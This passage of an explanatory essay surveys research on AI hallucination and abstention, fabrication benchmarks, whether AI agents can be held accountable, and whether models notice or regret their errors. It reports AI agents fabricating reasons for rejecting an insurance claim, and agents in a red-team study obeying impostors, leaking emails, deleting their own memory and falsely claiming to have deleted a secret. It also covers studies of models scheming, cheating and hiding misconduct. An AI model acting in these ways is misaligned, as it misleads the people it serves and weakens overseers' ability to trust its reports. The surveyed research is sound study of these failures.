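So abstention avoids the older impossibility results, but it means giving up some right answers. Imamura stresses that the theorem describes the worst case and is not an estimate of how often real models fabricate. The theorem also doesn't apply to simpler subjects that a program can settle completely, such as arithmetic with addition only, or to any finite list of questions, because a program could in principle look up the answers in a table. The possible claim files of limited length form a finite, though enormous, list, so the theorem doesn't prevent an insurer's agent from getting every claim right.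 It matters much more to mathematicians who want a machine that can settle any conjecture.

### Why a model answers when it should abstain

None of these proofs rules out a model that abstains at the right moments. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten fairly small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, to find out why they often fail to abstain. They gave the models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others required several documents, one of which was missing.

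The researchers looked at the scores a model gives to every possible first token of its reply. They separated the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", from all the others, and compared the highest score in each group:

Δ = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

A Δ of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and a negative Δ predicts that it will abstain. These predictions were correct in 97.6 percent of cases. Δ also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81 percent of the time. Yet the models were still inclined to answer almost 30 percent of the unanswerable questions.

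Δ is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's many components. To find the important ones, the researchers fitted each component with an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. Most gates opened or closed according to the pressure. Components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promoted answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open promoted abstention. The researchers call these components, typically about 5 percent of the total, the commit-abstain circuit.

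In all ten models, the components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. By the time the abstention components act, the model is already leaning strongly towards an answer, and they are often too weak to reverse that lean.

The researchers then tried amplifying the circuit's components up to threefold. When they amplified the abstaining components, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7 percent, down from 29.6) but declined more answerable ones (41.5 percent, up from 32.0). Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effects, of similar size. Amplification makes a model more or less cautious without making it much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Even when the researchers amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold, the models tried to answer some unanswerable questions.

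Reading the circuit worked better than amplifying it. The researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the models' own inclination. A network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components did barely better than the models themselves, which suggests that the useful information is in the circuit. The method also helped on two sets of questions not used in training, although the average gain was smaller, at 6.9 percentage points.

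Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The overall accuracy implies that attempts to answer unanswerable questions fell much less, from about 30 to about 25 percent. An insurer that used this method would get a more helpful agent that was only slightly less prone to making things up.

As in Ferrara's experiments, a program that read a model's internal activity found more information there than the model's output revealed. Engineers can use this, since part of what a model needs to abstain is already present. But the study covers only questions that the model has no way of answering. Giving the wrong date for a birthday that appeared in the training text is a different kind of mistake, and the same circuit may not be responsible.

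### How often current models fabricate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs one of the few prominent tests that reward abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot search the web. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and warn them that a wrong answer is worse than none. Another model then marks each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The test's two main measures are:

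hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, among the questions it failed to get right. This differs from the share of all its answers that are false, so a model that knows nearly everything can still have a high rate if it guesses whenever it doesn't know. The net score deducts one point for each error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

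In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent.

Scores have since risen a great deal. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

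The leading models differ widely in how they get their scores. Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, at 68 percent. Its net score was 46, so it was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions. The other 10 percent were partial answers or abstentions, so its hallucination rate was about 22/32, or 69 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4 percent, so it was wrong on no more than about 4 percent of all questions. But it missed the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48 percent correctly.

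Gemini 4 Carbon had much of Fable's knowledge and much of Argon's caution. Its hallucination rate was 11 percent. That rate and its net score imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong.

Which of these models is best depends on how serious a mistake is. If errors carry no penalty, Fable's 68 percent beats Carbon's 59. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of three points per error, Fable would score about 2 out of 100 and Carbon about 45. These estimates are rough because the models might abstain more often if the instructions mentioned the penalty. Still, an insurer choosing a model for its claims agent would learn more from the error rate than from the number of correct answers.

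Argon's result counts against the argument in *The Lying Machine* that models can't tell where their knowledge ends. Argon gave wrong answers to only 4 percent of the questions it couldn't get right, so it has a fairly good practical grasp of its limits. Fable's result supports a weaker version of the argument, because it shows that a model can have more knowledge than its rivals and still be bad at recognising the gaps in it.

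Anthropic's own findings are consistent with this. The safety report it published with Fable 5.1, called a system card, also covers Mythos 5.1, which is the same model without Fable's safety filters. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only 2 percent of the questions on AA-Omniscience, and overconfidence kept it from improving on its predecessor, Mythos 5. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, it did not contradict its beliefs 85 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Mythos 5 and 95 percent for Opus 5.

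Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found cases in which it seemed to be aware that it was fabricating. Making the model better at recognizing what it doesn't know would not prevent those cases. Training would have to make it act on information it already represents internally. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues' small network did something similar by using signals that the models themselves failed to use.

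Mythos 5.1 did improve on Mythos 5 in two ways. It less often invented the contents of its inputs, and it less often claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. For an agent that reads claim files, these two measures probably matter more than a score on factual questions.

### Errors that survive a web search

AA-Omniscience tests a model's memory, and the obvious way to make up for poor memory is to let the model look things up. Some people think this has already solved the problem. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that language models no longer hallucinate.

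*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found otherwise early in the year, though newer models have since superseded the ones it tested. Its 950 opening questions covered legal cases, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program looked up the sources, read the full text where it could, and checked whether each source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as hallucinated.

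With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60.0 to 30.2 percent, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning fell from 53.8 to 38.2 percent. These figures aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, because Fan and colleagues divided by all the claims they checked and chose subjects that are difficult for models. They also counted true claims with the wrong citation as hallucinated, so the share of false claims must be lower than these rates.

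Web search helped much more with bad references than with claims that went beyond their sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent. But 29.5 percent of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's still went beyond what the cited source supported. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly cited the article that introduced SimpleQA, but wrongly claimed that the test covers knowledge that changes over time. The test's designers required answers that would not change.

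Part of this is an ordinary engineering problem. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they had to describe papers they hadn't read in full. The judging program also makes mistakes. In a check on about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9 percent of judgments about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent.

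Errors also tended to build up over a conversation. Between 3 and 20 percent of the bad references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, probably because the first answer remained in the context. The agent's false sentence about corrosion could likewise carry over into its later replies to Dunne, unless something leads it to retract the claim.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models often abstained when the item was made up, but were more likely to fabricate when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure item to make a guess worthwhile, but too little to make the guess correct. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rarely mentioned facts. The result also means that a company can't check its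 chatbot for fabrication just by asking about things that don't exist, because the chatbot may abstain on those questions and still invent details about the company's less popular products.

The false statement about the report from Dunne's plumber should be easier to catch than anything in HalluHard, because the report is short and already in the file. Before sending a letter, the insurer could have a second program check each statement against the documents and hold the letter back if any statement is unsupported. This would have stopped the sentence about corrosion. It would not have revealed the wrong photo label, because a letter can leave out what decided the claim even when every statement in it is true.

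## Whether an AI system could itself be held to account

Checking the agent's letters is the insurer's job, and Dunne can hold the insurer to account if it skips the check. Some agents, such as the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, have nobody behind them whom a victim can easily find. Cases like that have led some philosophers and engineers to ask whether people could hold the AI system itself to account. That would require at least five things:

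- People can identify the agent over time, so that the agent they penalise in June is the one that rejected the claim in March.
- The agent answers questions about its conduct.
- It has something to lose.
- It changes its conduct in response to criticism or penalties.
- The people it harmed recognise it as a party that can owe them an answer.

Dunne's agent answers questions, though falsely, and has little else that accountability requires. Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether a machine can have anything to lose.

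### Whether anyone can punish a machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Like Matthias, he thinks it may be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a choice they did not control. He then asks whether the machine could take the blame, and argues that it could not:

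1. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit target for blame or praise, and therefore for punishment or reward.
2. A machine can be responsible, then, only if people could punish it.
3. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer.
4. The suffering has to be morally compelling. If the machine turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.
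5. No machine in existence or in prospect can suffer in that way.

Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, confining it, damaging it and destroying it. These might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he doubts that they would be punishment. A victim's grieving relative would hardly be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. And if engineers built a robot that could suffer, it would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which is the kind of loss armies want robots in order to avoid. An insurer would face a similar but smaller problem, since it could also mistreat any agent it could punish.

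The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Sparrow's argument is a strong one against punishing today's machines, but people also hold each other to account by demanding explanations, ordering corrections and removing people from their posts. When a medical board strikes off a dangerous doctor, for example, it protects future patients whether or not the doctor minds.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate moral agency from responsibility. On their account, an agent must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without a prompt, and change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which people describe it. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold set on what observers can measure, and evil if any action violates it. An agent doesn't need free will,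 mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can qualify too.

For Dunne's agent, the threshold might be that every rejection has support in the claim file. A regulator could then identify the agent as the source of a wrong and withdraw it without blaming it. This is useful, but it resembles recalling a faulty car. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* takes the opposing view that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, because it is irrational to censure something that can't feel pride or shame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the more practical question of whether an agent that rewrites its own programming could release its designer from responsibility. Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent doesn't require that result, though a company might benefit from it.

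Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, defends a position between these two, arguing that a robot could be blameworthy without feeling pain, provided it had what he calls machine guilt. When people criticized it, the robot would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this would change how it valued its future options. Harland and colleagues' living-room agent has a crude version of machine guilt. A complaint makes it protect whatever it has just damaged, but it has no measure of how serious the damage was.

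Machine guilt might not satisfy victims. Cogley discusses the philosopher John Danaher's prediction that people will want retribution but won't think robots deserve it, and may scapegoat a programmer instead. Cogley replies that people may come to see robots as human enough to be worth punishing. He also notes that medieval people executed pigs for murder and condemned a rooster to death for laying an egg. Such punishments are a good reason not to treat public satisfaction as a test of accountability.

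### The comparison with companies

Companies are the best example of something that can be responsible without having feelings. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that some organised groups bear responsibility beyond that of their members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he extends the argument to machines. He cites the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would have filled that gap without requiring anyone to believe that the company could suffer.

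List doesn't argue that AI systems must be responsible because it would be convenient if they were. A hurricane may cause enormous damage that is nobody's fault, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He proposes three conditions:

- The entity can judge what is right or wrong and act on the judgment.
- It has the information it needs for that judgment, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over which option it takes.

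Companies can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees, which let outsiders challenge a company with reasons and get reasons back. List sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing the same. But this takes much more than conversation. Dunne's agent could exchange reasons with her at length without any of them being the reason it rejected her claim.

The comparison is weaker for penalties. Suppose a regulator fines Dunne's insurer $2 million. The company feels nothing, but its shareholders lose money, its executives may lose their bonuses, and someone senior asks what is wrong with the photo program. The fine works because it affects people. If the regulator fines the agent instead, either the money comes from the insurer, which has then paid the fine itself, or it comes from an account that nobody else has a claim on, and no person has a reason to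 fix anything.

List acknowledges a related difference, which is that people make up a company but only design and operate an AI system. He uses this to argue that an AI system's actions are not simply human actions. But it also means that there are no people within the system for a penalty to affect. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, likewise conclude that the differences between companies and AI agents make corporate responsibility the wrong model.

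Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, write that law needs "a guaranteed responsiveness to penalty". People respond to penalties partly because they can suffer, but Schmitz and Bryson say the responsiveness is what a bureaucracy needs from its staff. An AI system that reliably changed its conduct when penalised might therefore meet that need without feeling anything, though it would be hard to guarantee that it would keep responding this way.

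List's own proposal leaves open whether machines will ever be fit to be held responsible. He would let companies use autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets that standard or its legal representatives take on full responsibility, backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. An insurer would surely choose to have legal representatives take responsibility, and Dunne would again be dealing with the insurer.

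### A licence that a court can take away

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers for practical reasons. They propose to skip the question of what an AI system really is. A society can split up the bundle, for example by letting people sue an AI agent without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

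Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms someone. The victim has nobody to sue. They think such cases will become common, because some owners will die and others will hide behind anonymous companies or decentralised networks. They therefore reject the simpler rule that every agent must have a responsible human sponsor.

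Maritime law already has an answer to absent owners. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or concealed behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can arrest it, and if no owner comes forward to settle the claim, the court can sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues would do something similar for agents:

1. A registrar checks who operates the agent and what code it runs, then issues it with a title to do business.
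2. The agent has to hold money in escrow, or insurance, to cover damage it might cause. Leibo and colleagues call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with.
3. Companies that supply AI models check the title before serving the agent, and other agents refuse to deal with it if a court has penalised it.
4. If the agent causes harm, a court can take the money, restrict the agent's access to networks and computing power, or revoke its title.

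They also describe a version in which an agent's standing depends on its relationships. The agent could operate only if a supervisor had agreed to monitor it, and if the agent did harm, the supervisor would face a lighter penalty.

The escrow money is partly meant to give the agent something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that an AI system can be deterred if it owns property but not otherwise. Deterrence works only if the agent's decisions take account of the possible loss. Even if the loss wouldn't affect the agent's behavior, victims can still collect the money and a court can still stop a faulty agent.

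The ship comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is in one respect. A ship is valuable and can't be copied, so its owner has a strong reason to appear in court. An agent's software may be worth nothing at auction, which leaves only the escrow money. The owners who most want to hide also have the least reason to register, so the scheme depends on companies refusing service to unregistered agents. Leibo and colleagues expect the suppliers of large models to act as gatekeepers because they are few and easy to identify. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without its developer's involvement, so banks and cloud companies would have to check the registration of agents that use such models.

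### Identity and authority in deployed agents

Registration assumes that an agent can tell whom it answers to. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this on six agents running on OpenClaw, four using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, files that served as its memory, and access to the chat platform Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

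The agents mostly obeyed people who were not their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Ash then supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

In another test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity. The impostor told it to delete the files that held its memory and the description of its character, and it did. The impostor was also able to change Ash's name and give someone else administrative control. If a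 court had penalised Ash the day before, it would have been hard to say whether the penalised agent still existed.

Ash also had trouble answering for its conduct. It told a researcher that it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. After Ash published some researchers' names without their consent, one of them rejected every remedy it offered and demanded a bigger one. Ash removed names from its memory file and eventually agreed to leave the server, although it refused to delete the whole file. Then its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, and it immediately agreed to stay. Ash responded to criticism, but it couldn't tell when it had done enough, and it gave way to whoever was pressing it at the time.

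In a more encouraging case, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira accepted the criticism and said it would stop granting such requests from that researcher. These agents keep memory files, so a change like this could outlast the conversation, which the promise to Dunne could not.

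Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not try to measure how often they do. The software was an early version, and some attacks failed. They conclude that under current designs, responsibility in these systems can't be clearly attributed or enforced. They argue that part of the problem can't be patched, because a model receives its owner's orders and everyone else's text as the same kind of tokens.

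That is a good argument against relying on the model to check identities, but the surrounding software can do some of the checking. It could compare account IDs in every channel and require the real owner's approval to delete memory files. Shapira and colleagues accept that account IDs would help on Discord, though they expect the check to be harder across many platforms. Comparing IDs also wouldn't stop an agent from obeying an instruction hidden in an email that its owner had asked it to read.

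### Copies, switches and shields

Even an agent with a secure identity could escape a penalty if someone can easily replace it. Leibo and colleagues say that AI agents lack "identity friction", meaning the difficulty of becoming someone else. A person can't easily swap their face and relationships for new ones, but an agent may be able to copy itself and get new credentials.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If an agent's operator gains G from a fraud and has a probability q of getting caught, a penalty P deters the fraud only if:

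q × P > G

To deter a fraud worth $5,000 that has a one in ten chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $50,000. If the only penalty is losing the agent's title, and setting up a new agent costs $20, the penalty is only about $20. A deposit of more than $50,000 would restore the deterrent, but it would also keep out many small, honest operators. Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent records of which agent created which, and a probation period for new agents whose operator has had an agent penalised. Both measures depend on tracing the operator or the original agent.

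A designer can also switch off an agent's response to penalties. People can't delete their fear of prison, which is largely why the law can count on it. Cogley's machine guilt would be software, and an update could remove it, perhaps by accident. A regulator could retest an agent after each update, but then the operator would be responsible for passing the test. Making the response impossible to remove would also be risky, because an agent that gave great weight to keeping its money or licence would have a reason to hide its mistakes. People also need to be able to correct an agent that misjudges what it stands to lose.

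The most worrying objection is that owners could use an accountable machine to shield themselves from liability. The Roman fund capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. Suppose Dunne's insurer registers its agent with a deposit of $50,000, and the agent wrongly rejects 1,000 claims worth $3,000 each. If the customers could recover only the deposit, they would get $50 each and the insurer would keep nearly $3 million. Bryson had this danger in mind when she compared AI legal persons to shell companies.

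Leibo and colleagues mean their proposal mainly for agents whose owners nobody can find, and they would also pursue the operator where there is one. The deposit should therefore add to the owner's liability and never replace it. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost. They argue that AI doesn't make ethics sinks inevitable and that they result from decisions about how to design a system and the organisation around it. An insurer that gave its claims agent a separate legal identity and a small deposit would have made such a decision.

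### What engineers can build and what others must grant

Engineering could supply a good deal of what accountability requires, but each part also depends on somebody outside the machine.

| Part | What engineers could build | What law or society must add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Secure credentials and a record of copies | A register, and a rule on which copies inherit a penalty |
| Answers | Logs of what the agent received and did | A right to ask, and a person who must reply if the agent can't |
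| Something to lose | Decisions that take account of a possible loss | Property or a licence that a court can take away |
| Changed conduct | A link from a confirmed fault to later decisions | Someone with authority to decide what was a fault |
| Recognition | Nothing that would secure it | Acceptance by the people the agent harmed |

Logs are the most straightforward item. List endorses Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box" that would record an AI system's inputs and internal status, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

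Giving an AI system legal status would be easier than it sounds. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law recognised the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, without claiming that it was conscious. A legislature could already give an AI agent some form of legal status. But the river's status rests on a relationship that people already had with it, so legal status alone might not lead people to accept an AI agent as the one who owes them an answer.

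Recognition without fair procedure can also go wrong. After Ash disabled its own email to protect the researcher's secret, another AI agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The researcher had asked for the deletion and approved it twice. Ash's owner was the one with a grievance, because he had lost an email set-up that took a long time to get working, but the listing did nothing for him and he reinstalled the set-up himself.

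## Whether models notice their errors and have anything like regret

A court could collect an AI agent's deposit whether or not the agent regretted anything, but the people the agent harmed might still care whether it did. Dunne's agent wrote that it was sorry, but critics say it felt no regret.

Regret has several parts, and it is easier to look for them separately. A person who regrets an act:

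- recognises that it turned out badly,
- sees that they could have acted otherwise,
- owns the act as theirs, and
- feels bad about it.

Someone can have some of these without the others. A chess player going over a lost game may have the first three and very little of the fourth.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used an example in his 1976 essay *Moral Luck* to show that people regret their own acts differently from other events. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab may be horrified and wish it had not happened. The driver wishes that too, but he also thinks that *he* killed the child, and he may want to do something for the family that nobody would expect of the passenger. Williams called this agent-regret. It isn't guilt, because the driver did nothing wrong, and his friends will rightly tell him so. Yet they would think less of him if he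 accepted this too readily and felt only what the passenger feels.

A human claims handler who had no reason to doubt the photo label would be in a similar position. She would not be guilty of anything, but she would still be the person who turned Dunne down. To have agent-regret, an AI agent would have to treat the rejection as its own doing, not just register that a claim went wrong.

### Noticing a mistake

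Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, described small models as "regretful" after errors in school-level maths. They trained the models only on correct solutions to computer-generated problems. In one problem, the number of film studios at a school is the sum of two other numbers. A model makes a mistake if it starts to define that number before working out the other two, and it can't delete what it has written.

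The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads one fact from a model's internal activity, to tell whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to be calculated. The probe was right 99 percent of the time across all quantities, but it detected only about 60 percent of the mistakes the model had just made. The lower figure matters more for the question of regret, because a model can only regret mistakes it has made.

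Ye and colleagues also explain why a model would write an error that then shows up in its own internal activity. Before the model names a quantity, it has to process all the quantities at once. Afterwards it can focus its processing on what that quantity depends on, which makes the error easier to detect.

They used this in a method called "retry upon regret". Whenever the probe detected an error, the software deleted the sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. This improved accuracy more than beam search did, a standard method that explores several continuations at once. The models could also learn to correct themselves without a probe if their original training text included wrong steps followed immediately by corrections. Adding such examples later, through light training, did not help much, although light training was enough to teach a model to detect errors.

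The word "regretful" overstates this result. The probe detected whether a sum could be done yet, which is at most the first part of regret. In the retry method, software outside the model acted on that signal.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied whether models act on such knowledge on their own. They define retraction as a model acknowledging, without a prompt from the user, that the answer it just gave is wrong. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. They then asked the model in a separate conversation where Clinton was born, and kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it, so in every remaining case the model had the knowledge it needed to catch its mistake.

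Finally, they showed the model its original answer and let it continue writing. The table gives the share of wrong answers that it retracted. The second set of questions asked for the child of a little-known parent, such as Joe Jackson, the father of Michael Jackson.

| Model | People with a given profession and birthplace | Children of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
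| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |

When the models retracted an answer, the answer was wrong 77 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

The rates may be low because the model represents its answer as right when it gives it, or because it represents the answer as wrong and does not say so. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, then applied it to the models' own answers. The probe predicted poorly whether an answer was true but predicted well whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia conclude that the first explanation is correct, and call what the probe reads the model's momentary belief. The cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 seemed aware that it was fabricating seem to fit the second explanation better, so the explanation may differ between models.

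### Changing the belief

Yang and Jia then changed the momentary belief to see whether retraction would change with it. They calculated a direction in the model's internal activity:

v = average activity after right answers − average activity after wrong answers

They added or subtracted a multiple of v only at the last token of the model's answer. Subtracting it, which makes the model treat its answer as wrong, led the models to retract more than 70 percent of their answers. Adding it almost eliminated retractions.

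This shows the belief helps cause the retraction, but subtracting v did not make the models better at separating wrong answers from correct ones. The 70 percent includes correct answers. In one version of the test, Llama retracted 97 percent of its wrong answers after the change, but only half of its retractions were justified, and it would have scored about the same by retracting everything.

Training worked better. The researchers trained Llama to follow each answer with a statement that it was or was not correct. On new questions about professions and birthplaces, it then retracted 85 percent of its wrong answers, up from 26 percent, although the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent. On the questions about parents, both figures reached about 90 percent. The probe's readings also matched more closely whether the answers were correct, which suggests that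 the model had learned to judge its answers better, not just to repeat a phrase.

Llama sometimes failed to retract a wrong answer simply because it stopped writing. On the first set of questions, it ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74 percent of cases. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, forcing it to continue, it retracted 57 percent of its wrong answers instead of 26 percent. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about parents.

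These rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Yang and Jia left out models that produce a reasoning trace, because those models already interrupt themselves often with remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not right". So an insurer's agent may correct many errors in its reasoning trace before a customer sees anything. But Dunne's agent withdrew its claim about the plumber's report only after she objected, and then gave her another false reason.

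Fewer studies have directly examined the second part of regret, seeing that one could have acted otherwise. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained a model that could often predict how its answer would have differed without a particular hint. Such a model could in principle tell Dunne that it would have approved her claim without the photo label. But that would still be a statement about how two inputs lead to two outputs, which a well-informed outsider could also make.

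### Owning up

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, describes a method for training models to admit misconduct. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that has cheated on a coding task loses no reward by admitting it.

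The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to make it fabricate, break instructions, scheme or cheat. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of misconduct it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22 percent if it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, and about half if it misbehaved in only 9 percent. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest, so much of the model's honesty was there before the training.

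Like an amnesty, the arrangement helps establish what happened but gives little evidence of regret. It can still be useful as a safety measure. Dunne's insurer would benefit from an agent that privately reported having cited a statement the plumber never made. But the agent could report the wrong photo label only if it had noticed the error.

A confession also doesn't show that the model treats the act as its own, because one could report somebody else's act just as accurately. Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words comes closer to testing this. Whether Claude accepted a word as its own depended partly on its earlier internal activity, much as the driver's regret depends on the fact that he was at the wheel. The comparison is limited because the driver really did hit the child, while Claude hadn't chosen the words that Lindsey planted.

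### A probe for the word "regret"

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, looked for regret in the internal activity of three Llama 2 models. They started with 1,356 questions and gave the models fake evidence to elicit wrong answers. They then subtly hinted that something was wrong and asked, "Do you regret your previous answer?" Finally, they supplied the real evidence and asked which previous answer the model regretted.

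The researchers recorded the models' activity wherever the word "regret" appeared in the second and third answers. For comparison, they recorded it at equivalent positions in the first answer, where the model had expressed no regret. In the later layers, a probe distinguished the two with at least 97 percent accuracy.

This measures the language of regret. One set of recordings was taken where the model was producing the word "regret" and the other where it was producing something else, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word, which the questions had also put in the model's context. The procedure, as the paper describes it, would even count "I do not regret my answer" as an example of regret. A better test would train the probe on these answers and then try it on cases where a model admits an error without using the word, or uses the word without admitting anything, as in "We regret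 to inform you".

The paper also reports that disabling certain neurons, the network's individual units, made regret harder to detect. In the largest model, the researchers disabled 7,889 of the 8,192 neurons in one layer, leaving only the 303 they had classed as unrelated to regret. The probe's accuracy fell to 49 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Disabling the same number at random left it at almost 100 percent, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model became less likely to admit its errors, which would be much better evidence of something that works like regret.

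### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did test for changes in behaviour. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "regretful", "remorseful", "ashamed" and "sorry". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They then fed the stories back through the model and calculated a pattern for each emotion, much as Lindsey had done for bread. The baseline was the average activity across all emotions. They also removed whatever the patterns had in common with emotionally neutral text.

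The resulting patterns respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The dose was 1,000 milligrams in one version of the message and 8,000 in another. The larger dose, which is dangerous, strengthened the "terrified" pattern, most clearly just before Claude's reply began.

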